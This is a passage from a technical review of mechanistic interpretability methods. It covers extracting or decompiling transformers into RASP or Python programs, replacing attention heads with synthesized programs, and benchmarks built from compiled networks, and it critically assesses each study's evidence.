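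A large model has many more layers in which errors could build up. In practice they usually don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst case, which would give up the certainty of a proof. A proof also requires a formal definition of correct behaviour, which is easy to write for finding the largest number but hard for answering questions helpfully.

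### Choosing between accounts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn to the philosophy of science for ways to choose between accounts. They draw on four traditions and collect what they call explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides accuracy, they give special weight to three:

- **Simplicity:** the account is short, though its length can mean the number of parts it names, the information needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
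- **Fruitfulness:** the account predicts data that its author did not have.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small edit improves log(accuracy) − complexity.

The bare sentence about induction is easy to vary, because adding "most recent" or "all earlier" could make it more accurate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well for accuracy and making testable claims, but poorly for fruitfulness and connecting different behaviours. They rate compact proofs highly because these reward accuracy and simplicity together. However, they note that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. The ratings are their own judgements, and Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs.

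The virtues don't always determine a single best account, because the three kinds of simplicity can rank accounts differently and a more accurate account is often less simple. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the same two researchers argue that the best explanation also depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's performance needs more detail than someone who wants to make a crude change to the model.

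In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on the steps between an experiment and a claim about a mechanism. Information that researchers can read from a network may not affect its behaviour, and a component that does affect the behaviour may not have the function they assign to it. Researchers could also label every component correctly and still not know how the components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat these as separate questions, and to ask first whether heads, neurons or features are the right units.

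They take many of their examples from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The temporary silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Ablating an attention head can mislead for a similar reason, as in the case of the backup name movers.

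To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, could lower the logit of "John" directly or steer the name movers' attention away from it. Ablating the heads and measuring only the output can't distinguish these roles. Intervening on the heads should change where the name movers attend only if the heads steer that attention, and Wang and colleagues found this change.

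## Programs extracted from networks trained on algorithmic tasks

In the examples so far, people wrote each program or formula after studying a network by hand. Several teams have tried to automate this by extracting code from small networks, each trained on a single task such as sorting or counting. Some redesign the network so it is easy to convert into code, while others convert ordinary transformers. Most of this work builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

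### Attention as a programming language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021. Its main operations are:

- **select**, which compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition, such as "holds the same token"
- **aggregate**, which averages some value over the positions selected for each query
- **elementwise operations**, which change the value at each position separately

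Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to MLPs. In simplified notation, the induction circuit takes two lines:

```
prev = aggregate(select(key position = query position - 1), token)
next = aggregate(select(key's prev = query's token), token)
```

Aggregate averages all the matches, so on A B C A D A these lines give B and D equal weight, as the causal model of induction did. Some dialects of RASP select only the closest match, and in those the same two lines give D, so readers need to know which dialect the extracted code uses.

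A transformer can carry out any RASP program, and researchers can compile such programs into weights. But Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) point out in *Learning Transformer Programs* that there is no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program.

### Transformers that convert into Python

Friedman and colleagues avoided the problem by training transformers under constraints that guarantee a translation. They call the results Transformer Programs. Each component writes to its own slot in the residual stream instead of adding to a shared sum, so the stream becomes a list of named variables. The components are also much simpler than usual:

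- An attention head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A learned table gives the key value that matches each query value, and the head copies from the closest match.
- A second type of head counts matches instead of copying.
- An MLP is a lookup table from a few variables to one new variable.

Training proceeds by small adjustments, but choosing a variable or a table entry is a discrete choice, so the network starts with a weighted mixture of all the options for each choice. During training, a setting called the temperature is gradually lowered, a process known as annealing, until each mixture puts nearly all its weight on one option. The researchers then keep the most likely option for each choice, and a fixed procedure translates the resulting discrete network into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

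One of these networks learned a version of induction, matching each letter to a number that had followed the same letter earlier. In the code, the first head is a table in which position 2 reads position 1, position 4 reads position 3, and so on, but position 9 reads position 0. A reader can summarize this table as "copies the previous token", but that summary is wrong for the last entry.

Friedman and colleagues report that their networks did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size on sorting, bracket matching and some simple language tasks. Later work gives a less favourable picture. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 such networks on nine tasks and counted how many complete answers were right, whereas earlier studies had counted individual tokens. These are the best networks for five of the tasks:

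| Task | Tokens right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

### Reading the code to find mistakes

The counting program scored perfectly on test samples but still contains an error. It should replace each value in a list with the number of times that value occurs, but given seven 4s, it outputs six at every position instead of seven. Lee and colleagues found the cause in the code. The attention head correctly counts seven, but the list of possible answers stops at six because no training example required a seven. Someone who read only the counting step would have wrongly expected the program to output seven.

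They then ran a second network of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42 of them, about one in 8,000, and each of those inputs contained a value that appeared six or seven times. After they added training examples in which values appeared more often, five retrained networks were right on every input. In this case, readable code led to a diagnosis and a repair, and there were few enough possible inputs to check the repair on all of them.

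The ranking program was harder to understand. It should list the values in order of frequency, so the answer for 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 is 4, 3, 1. The program gives 4, 4, 1. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s, but the program then multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer. For the second place in the ranking, the scores are:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
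| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Every step of the program is readable, but the answer depends on a sum of many learned weights, much as in a bag of heuristics. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

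Annealing can also damage a network. One addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures. The program extracted at that point got 14.2% of the sums right (under a slightly different scoring rule). By the end of training, when the choices were discrete, the network's accuracy was 56.1%. On another task, five networks all exceeded 99.8% accuracy during training, but only one of the final programs was perfect. The final program may therefore reveal little about the more accurate network that came before it.

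### Formulas from networks that pass single numbers

In 2024, Michaud and colleagues published MIPS, a method for extracting programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state after each item. MIPS approximates a trained network's states with whole numbers, then searches for formulas that reproduce how the states change. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) says that MIPS therefore does not suit tasks whose intermediate values are fractions.

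Their own method combines the search for formulas with a redesigned transformer, the Discrete Transformer. Its stream is a list of single numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP turns two numbers into one. The code comes out in four stages:

1. **Annealing.** During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. By the end, each component reads particular numbers from the stream, and each head attends to one position at a time.
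2. **Tests for attention.** The researchers check each head against two hypotheses. In one, the head always copies from the same distance back. In the other, it copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They accept a hypothesis if the head's attention fits it on a large enough share of the validation data.
3. **Symbolic regression for the MLPs.** They record each MLP's inputs and outputs. A search program then combines and modifies candidate formulas until it finds a short one that fits the data.
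4. **Assembly.** The network's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. The procedure drops terms with small weights and traces the others back to the input, replacing each number with its copying rule or formula.

For example, one task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. After combining two heads that copy the same bit, the extracted program is:

```
prev   = the previous bit
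m      = 3.57 × (prev - 0.41) × (bit - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 × m + 0.17 × bit + 0.17 × prev
```

This multiplies out to very nearly bit + prev − 2 × bit × prev, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks that both methods could attempt, while MIPS had reached that accuracy on 21. Their programs also fitted five tasks with fractional values, such as a moving average. They left out some tasks in advance because the formula search could not express the rule, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

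The four imperfect programs were for binary addition (99%), balanced brackets (98%), binary division by three (67%) and the motion of a charged particle in a magnetic field (2%). In each case, the program's average squared error was close to the network's own training error. The networks had apparently failed to learn these tasks properly, so the extraction probably did not cause the errors.

### Code that runs but explains little

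An accurate program can still be a poor explanation. The program for keeping a running total modulo 3 has an accuracy of 1.00. If s is the old total plus the new number, its output is roughly:

0.16s − 0.53 × (1.25/(s + 0.59) + 1.05/(s − 2.53) − 1.69)

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula rounds to the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. For s = 5, it gives about 1.35, although the remainder is 2. The program can still be right on every input in the task, because the old total and the new number add up to at most 4 if both are below 3. But the formula is a curve through five points, and a reader would struggle to recognise remainders in it.

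The program for an ordinary running total is easy to read but works only for lists of ten numbers. It adds the latest total to the number nine places back, which is the next number to add because the totals come right after the ten inputs. With 20 inputs, the next number would be 19 places back, so the program would add the wrong one.

The design of the network also affects which algorithm researchers find. To output the larger of two numbers, the network normally computed prev + max(0, current − prev) with an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, attention heads copied the larger number directly. Both programs accurately describe their networks, but neither is evidence about how an ordinary transformer finds a maximum.

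The method also recognises only the attention patterns on its list, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a third hypothesis to extract a program that looks up a value by its key. Larger networks produced longer code because several heads learned the same function. The program extracted from a four-layer network for a simulated spring had 96 lines. A penalty on the output weights reduced this to 34 with little error.

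### Translating an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way. They translate each network into a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, then remove as much of the program as they can. Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP has the same smoothly varying attention weights as a transformer.

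The translation relies on the stream being a sum. At the start, each position's vector is a token part plus a position part. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it splits into four terms:

(token + position) × (token + position) = token × token + token × position + position × token + position × position

Each term becomes one select line in the program. The first, for example, depends only on which tokens the two positions hold.

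Layer normalization rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the input before each component reads it, so the parts no longer contribute independently. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this amount with a constant would barely change the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, there is a D-RASP program with the same outputs as the network.

This program can be enormous because each route through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2 variables become 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it could compare. The full translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

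The researchers never write all of these out. They first prune connections between whole components, then split the remaining connections into individual routes and prune again. Pruning replaces a connection with a learned constant. The procedure keeps the network's output probabilities close to their original values while penalising the number of connections that remain.

Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with ready-made operations from a library, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query". They accept a replacement if the program still agrees with the network often enough.

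Huang and colleagues measure agreement by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same response. When the output has multiple tokens, every token must match. They call a decompilation successful if match accuracy reaches 90%, and they keep the shortest program that meets this threshold.

### From 16 million lines to three

For the most frequent character, pruning leaves three lines, which in simplified notation are:

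```
share      = aggregate(all positions, token)
logits     = share
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The program's first line averages the tokens at all positions. On "b a b c b", the shares are 0.6 for b and 0.2 each for a and c, so b gets the highest logit. For a one-layer network on the same task, the initial 56-line translation reduces to an equivalent three-line program.

Another network copies a list of numbers that contains no repeats. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it writes the list out again. The main part of its program is:

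```
a1     = aggregate(select(key position = query position - 1), token)
a2     = aggregate(select(key's a1 = query's token), token)
logits = a2
```

Apart from special rules for starting and stopping, this is the induction circuit. After the network writes 14, the program looks for a position where a1 is 14, finds 23 there and outputs it. No number repeats, so there is only one earlier match and the program never has to choose between several.

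Other programs need more interpretation. The sorting program has a table of attention scores, which are highest for keys slightly larger than the query. After 9, the network therefore attends mostly to 10 if the list contains it. A later step picks the number with the most attention, or ends the list if attention is spread out because there is no larger number. No library operation fits these two steps, so the researchers interpreted the first from a heat map and the second from sample inputs and outputs.

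In the published programs, library operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits and 19% of the MLP operations. The code runs automatically, but people still have to interpret much of it.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones (length generalization) if the task has a short RASP program. Earlier evidence concerned which programs transformers *could* carry out, but not whether trained networks contained them.

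The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the network that generalized best was chosen.

| Type of task | Networks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalizes to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalizes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all balanced strings of brackets. In formal-language tasks, the network has to output which symbols could come next at every point in a string.

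The pattern supports the conjecture, but the link is looser when the researchers train ten networks per task from different random starting weights:

| Task | Decompiled | Generalized | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 8 | 4 |
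| Three interleaved majority votes | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At least three networks generalized but could not be converted into programs, and at least three had short programs but did not generalize. So by these measures a short program is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, although the two usually occur together.

The last column is also relevant to whether an account is unique. The ten networks trained on the most-frequent-character task had seven different circuits after pruning but only one program. The program does not specify which head or layer performs each step, so it can describe networks with different circuits. However, anyone who wants to intervene on a network still needs its circuit to know where each step happens.

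### What a 90% match leaves out

A program can pass even if it disagrees with the network on one input in ten. The published programs had an average match accuracy of 95%, but the average doesn't show whether the disagreements are scattered at random or include every string of a certain kind. Random samples can also miss rare failures. The counting network failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, and most samples of a thousand would have included none of them.

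Match accuracy also depends little on whether a program predicts the network's mistakes, because a good network makes so few. The one-layer network for the most frequent character was right on 98.4% of strings between 101 and 150 characters long. Its three-line program always picks the most frequent character, so it cannot predict any of the mistakes in the other 1.6%. A program could score far above 90% by solving the task, even if the network used a different method.

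The threshold is much harder to reach on some tasks than on others. If the program and the network agree on 99.8% of individual tokens, and disagreements are independent, they agree on all of a 50-token answer only about 90% of the time. On a task with a single yes-or-no answer, random guessing would match the network half the time.

The score for the algorithmic tasks compares only top answers, so a program that gives b a probability of 51% matches a network that gives it 99%. The score also ignores intermediate steps. The method provides some evidence for those steps, since every line that survives pruning comes from a route through the real network, but the researchers choose the learned constants and library operations for their effect on the output. An interchange intervention on a1 in the copying program would directly test whether the network uses the previous token as the program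 predicts.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues regard the failures on networks that don't generalize as a scientific finding. They suggest that such networks use tangled heuristics that no short program can express. Some of their evidence supports this. When they kept the original layer normalization and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match.

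Other results make a failure to extract a program harder to interpret. The addition network got only 50% of sums right even at the lengths it had trained on, so it had no working addition algorithm to extract. Failure can also depend on the range of test inputs, because a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, where a network that doesn't generalize may give erratic answers. Six networks were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. When the researchers required a match only on short inputs, three of the six passed the layer-normalization test that decompilation requires, while the other three still had match accuracies near zero.

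The bracket languages provide the clearest counterexample to a strong reading of failure. For brackets nested at most four deep, the extracted program has four lines. It compares the number of opening and closing brackets so far:

- Another opening bracket is allowed if the difference is less than 4.
- A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening brackets than closing ones.
- The string may end if the numbers are equal.

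Changing the 4 to a 3 gives a program for brackets nested at most three deep, so a short program for that task exists. The network trained on it scored 100% at every tested length, but decompilation failed because a constant could not replace its layer normalization. The network may use a version of the short program that depends on layer normalization, or it may use something else, and the failure doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short algorithm because of layer normalization, but think this is uncommon.

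### Covering every length

Huang and colleagues argue that a program can describe a network's behaviour across input lengths, while a circuit usually applies to only one template and length. In the copying task, for example, the number to copy next could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn over individual positions would connect every position to the output. It would not specify which connection matters for a given list, and a longer list would need a new diagram. The program replaces all these connections with one condition, that a1 at the key equals the token at the query.

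The program covers lists of any length because it includes the condition, not because it is written as code. A role diagram can include the same condition, as the one for induction did, and would then cover lists of any length too. The running-total program lacks such a condition. It is executable Python, but it uses a fixed distance of nine places, so it works only for sequences of ten.

The same applies within D-RASP. A program that uses numbered positions needs a table entry for each one, unless a general rule such as "one position earlier" replaces the table. The program for finding the most frequent character uses no position information, so it gives an answer for a string of any length. Huang and colleagues compared it with the network on strings of up to 150 tokens, and their agreement on longer strings is untested.

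## Programs that replace attention heads in language models

Huang and colleagues' programs each describe a whole network, but only a small one trained on a single task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) work on one attention head at a time, which lets them study ordinary language models with hundreds of heads. For each head, they look for a Python program that takes a sentence and computes where the head will attend. They then replace the head's attention weights with the program's and measure how much worse the model becomes.

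The study covered four models: GPT-2 small (144 attention heads), BERT (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3B (672). Unlike the other three, BERT lets a token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

### From attention maps to Python

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on text from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and record each head's attention map. The map is a table of the weight that each token gives to every other token.
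2. Summarise the strongest weights as a list of token pairs. Give the list to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that reproduces the map from the sentence alone. The function can use standard tools for parsing English.
3. Compare the function's maps with the real ones, and show Claude the sentences on which it did best and worst.
4. Ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on held-out sentences.

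This gave one program per head, 1,664 in all, for about $150 in fees. Many of the GPT-2 heads turned out to fit a very simple kind of program:

```
for each token i:
    weight from i to the first token = 1
    every other weight from i = 0
```

### Measuring the overlap

Hayes and colleagues score a program by its overlap with the real map (intersection over union), summed over all pairs of tokens:

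overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

When the program above runs on the two-token text "Mia sat", "Mia" can attend only to itself. Suppose "sat" gives "Mia" a weight of 0.7 and itself 0.3.

| Pair | Real | Predicted | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia → Mia | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mia → sat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat → Mia | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| sat → sat | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
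| Sum | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or 74%. A program that splits each token's attention evenly would get 82% here without finding any pattern, so an overlap means little without a baseline. Hayes and colleagues used even attention and two kinds of random attention as baselines, and their best programs beat all three in every model.

Because each token's attention weights add up to one, a program that puts a share d of the attention in the wrong place has an overlap score of (1 − d)/(1 + d). In the example, d is 0.15.

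For each head, the researchers chose the best-fitting program from all those written for the same model. The mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, which means the programs put roughly 18%, 15% and 12% of the attention in the wrong place. (The paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%.) The researchers suggest that heads in larger models are more specialised and therefore easier to describe. But they also had about 700 programs to choose from for each of the two larger models, compared with 144 for GPT-2, and the best program in a larger set will tend to fit better.

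The programs fitted BERT's heads much less well than those of the other models. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to BERT's two-way attention, which allows more complicated patterns. The other models are also slightly easier to fit, because any program gets their first token right and has only two weights to predict for the second.

### Putting the program in the head's place

An overlap score weights all attention equally, though some of it may matter more to the network's output. Suppose a head attends to the first token from 19 of the 20 tokens in a sentence and does something useful only at the other one. A program that always attends to the first token misses the useful part and still scores 19/21, or about 90%. Hayes and colleagues report that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

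Replacement is a more direct test. The researchers began with the heads whose programs fitted best and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They compared the programs with two alternatives:

| In place of the head's attention | Effect on perplexity |
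|---|---|
| Best-fitting program | as little as 16% higher, averaged over three models, with a quarter of the heads replaced |
| Nothing (the head's output is zero) | worse than programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B; about the same in TinyLlama until roughly a quarter of the heads are gone |
| Program from the wrong category | over 1,000% higher with only 5% to 10% of the heads replaced |

For the last row, the programs were sorted into six categories, and each head's replacement was picked at random from a category other than the head's own. The check that the categories were clearly different failed for all three models. Some of the "wrong" programs were therefore probably not very wrong, so the failed check can't explain why they did so much damage.

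### Heads that add almost nothing

In TinyLlama, deleting the heads that the programs fit best does as little harm as replacing them with those programs. Hayes and colleagues think most of these heads have an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives most of the attention weight although it has little to do with the text.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, discuss why a head that attends mostly to a sink token can be close to idle. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the sink's value vector is often nearly zero. Suppose a head gives 98% of its weight to a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 2% to tokens with value vectors of length 5. The head's output then has length at most 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.2, so deleting the head has little effect on the rest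 of the model.

The same numbers may explain why a wrong program is much worse than no program. If the program puts all the attention weight on one ordinary token, the head's output has length 5, about 25 times its usual length, and later layers receive information that the head normally leaves out.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models. On average, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero, choosing different heads for each input, and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output. Checking only attention weights missed some inactive heads, because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

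"Attends to the first token" is a correct program for a sink head, but it would be more useful to know that the head is usually idle. It may be idle only on some kinds of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama 2 in which how much deleting a head hurt performance could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A program fitted to simple stories could therefore easily miss what a head does with computer code.

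Hayes and colleagues also tested other kinds of text, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. They found that replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the models' accuracy, and concluded that the method can almost completely capture what those heads do. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because deleting the heads in GPT-2 gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them until about half were gone. Accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that the programs captured anything. The same was true in TinyLlama up to about a third of the heads. With only 200 questions per set, a drop of a few points would also be easy to miss.

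### A rival that never reads the text

Replacing a head with a program can also work better than deleting the head, even if the program doesn't capture how the head responds to a particular sentence. Many heads have a typical pattern that depends mostly on position, such as attending to a token a few places back. A fixed table of average attention weights can reproduce this pattern. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend? (2022)* had already tested pretrained models by replacing their attention maps with constant ones.

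In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of GPT-2 small, picked the heads whose attention varied least between texts, and replaced each head's attention weights with a fixed table of their averages. The rest of the model, including the value vectors, still depended on the text.

| Heads fixed | When | Increase in perplexity |
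|---|---|---|
| 25% | halfway through training | 0.77% |
| 50% | halfway through training | 2.49% |
| 25% | after training | 8.17% |

The last row is closest to what Hayes and colleagues did, since the rest of the model could not adapt. The increase of 8% from tables that don't depend on the text makes the 16% from programs that do look less impressive. The two studies used different models, texts and ways of choosing heads, so this doesn't show that average patterns would do better in a direct comparison. But a program that analyses grammar should have to outperform the head's own average pattern, which is a harder test than outperforming uniform or random attention.

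Li and colleagues also deleted the same low-variance heads halfway through training. With half the heads deleted and the same amount of training text, perplexity rose by 3.03%, compared with 2.50% when those heads used average patterns in the same set of runs. So moving information between tokens in a fixed way was still somewhat useful.

### Programs written for other heads

Claude wrote each program after seeing a summary of one head's attention. But for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one Claude had written for a different head.

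In other words, a head's own program came first for six of GPT-2's 144 heads and for one of TinyLlama's 704. If the programs had been assigned to heads at random, the expected number would be about one in each model. Coming second would not matter much if many heads did the same thing and several programs described it almost equally well. But the differences in fit were large:

| Model | Mean overlap, own program | Mean overlap, best program |
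|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 61% |
| TinyLlama | 28% | 67% |

By the conversion above, an overlap of 28% means that more than half of the attention is in the wrong place. These programs were inaccurate even though they ran without errors, came from a capable model that was given the right evidence, and described patterns that a reader would find believable. Some included patterns that weren't in the data, such as a diagonal line of attention in a BERT head that had none.

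Hayes and colleagues conclude, more positively, that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It is reasonable to have Claude suggest candidate programs and to choose between them by overlap score, but the winning program's description then needs separate evidence. The researchers had a language model categorize the programs based on the comments in the code, and labelled each head with the category of its best program. A head can therefore count as "syntactic" because a program about grammar, written for another head, happened to overlap with it.

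A program that fits well can also compute its answer differently from the network. To imitate an induction head, it could search the sentence for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. The real head relies on information that a previous-token head has written. Once the program is in place, ablating the previous-token head no longer changes where the induction head attends, so the replacement has removed the connection that a circuit analysis is meant to explain.

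### Where a head looks and what it writes

The programs determine only the attention weights. The original head still computes the value vectors and turns their average into its output, so the programs don't describe what the head adds to the residual stream.

In the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to the correct name, but the name movers raise its logit and the negative ones lower it. A program such as "attend to the name that occurs only once" could fit the attention of both kinds of head perfectly without describing this difference. It would also pass the replacement test for both, because the original weights would still raise or lower the logit.

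Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to cover both halves. (Friedman also led the work on Transformer Programs.) They split each GPT-2 head's output into features and derive rules for when a feature becomes active. The rules come in three types:

- **Skip-gram rules:** a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", activates a feature for "English".
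- **Absence rules:** "Montreal" in the same place suppresses that feature.
- **Counting rules:** the feature is active only if one pattern occurs often enough, or more often than another.

The rules use value vectors as well as attention scores, so "Montreal" can receive attention from a head and still make "English" less likely. Absence rules, which describe what suppresses a feature, are hard to find by reading the texts that activate the feature, because nothing suppressed it in those texts. Even in the first layer, over a quarter of features had absence rules.

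About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though they did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues did not put the rules into the model, so the rules' effect on its predictions is unknown. Each head has many features, so the full list of rules would also be as hard to read as a bag of heuristics.

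### Replacing other parts of the network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, applied the replacement test to explanations in ordinary language. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia-160M and had a language model write a sentence about each feature. Another language model then used each sentence to estimate how active the feature should be on a piece of text. The researchers fed these estimates back into Pythia.

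Replacing every feature this way made the model do about as badly as setting the MLP's output to zero. The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 features are active at a time, so even if the sentences ruled out 99% of the inactive ones, about 330 would still be switched on by mistake. In practice they ruled out about 80%, which leaves around 6,500. Adjusting the estimates to match how often each feature is active removed many false alarms, but it also switched off features that should have been active. Without this adjustment, the model did far worse than with the MLP's output set to zero.

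Replacing part of a model with formulas can do less damage, though the formulas don't always explain more. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, replaced MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas, mainly to make the model faster. They compressed each MLP's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then searched for a formula for each output. Replacing one of the 28 MLPs raised perplexity by 0.44, and replacing several harmed the model less than skipping the same layers. Most of the increase in perplexity came from the compression, not the formulas. But the 32 inputs are statistical mixtures of the model's activity with no known meaning, so a reader can calculate with the formulas without learning what the MLP does.

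The variables have clear meanings in McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They propose that a network represents a sentence as a set of words, each tied to a role such as subject or object. If f is the vector for a word and r is the vector for its role, the whole representation is:

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which keeps "cats chase dogs" distinct from "dogs chase cats". W and b are fitted to the network. McCoy and colleagues replaced the representations in several language models with the output of this equation, and the models' behaviour changed little.

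They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for words in roles they had not filled in the fitting data, which a stored list of sentences could not do. It describes what the finished representation contains, while the Python programs describe where heads attend during the computation. Neither explains how the layers determine which word is the subject.

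## Explanations graded against a known answer

Nobody can look up what an attention head in GPT-2 does, so researchers often judge an account of it by comparing it with someone else's. They can grade accounts more directly by choosing an algorithm, building a network that runs it, and comparing accounts of that network with the algorithm.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, the language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

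```
is_x       = (token equals "x")
prevs      = select(key position <= query position)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

1. Trace the program as a graph of variables and the operations that produce them.
2. List the values that each variable could take.
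3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP, and each select and aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Arrange these parts in layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weights.

Here, an MLP computes is_x, and a head in the next layer computes frac_prevs by attending equally to every position so far. At position 4 each weight is 1/4, so the head outputs (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

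Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs did not closely match the original's (average cosine similarity about 0.8). It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network had a separate direction for every possible position. The correct explanation of the compressed network was therefore no longer known in advance.

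### More natural networks with the same circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train a new transformer to have the compiled network's circuit. They assign each of the circuit's variables to a component of the new network, then penalise the network in three situations:

- It gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- An interchange intervention on an assigned component gives a different output from the same swap in the compiled network.
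- A swap in any other component changes the answer.

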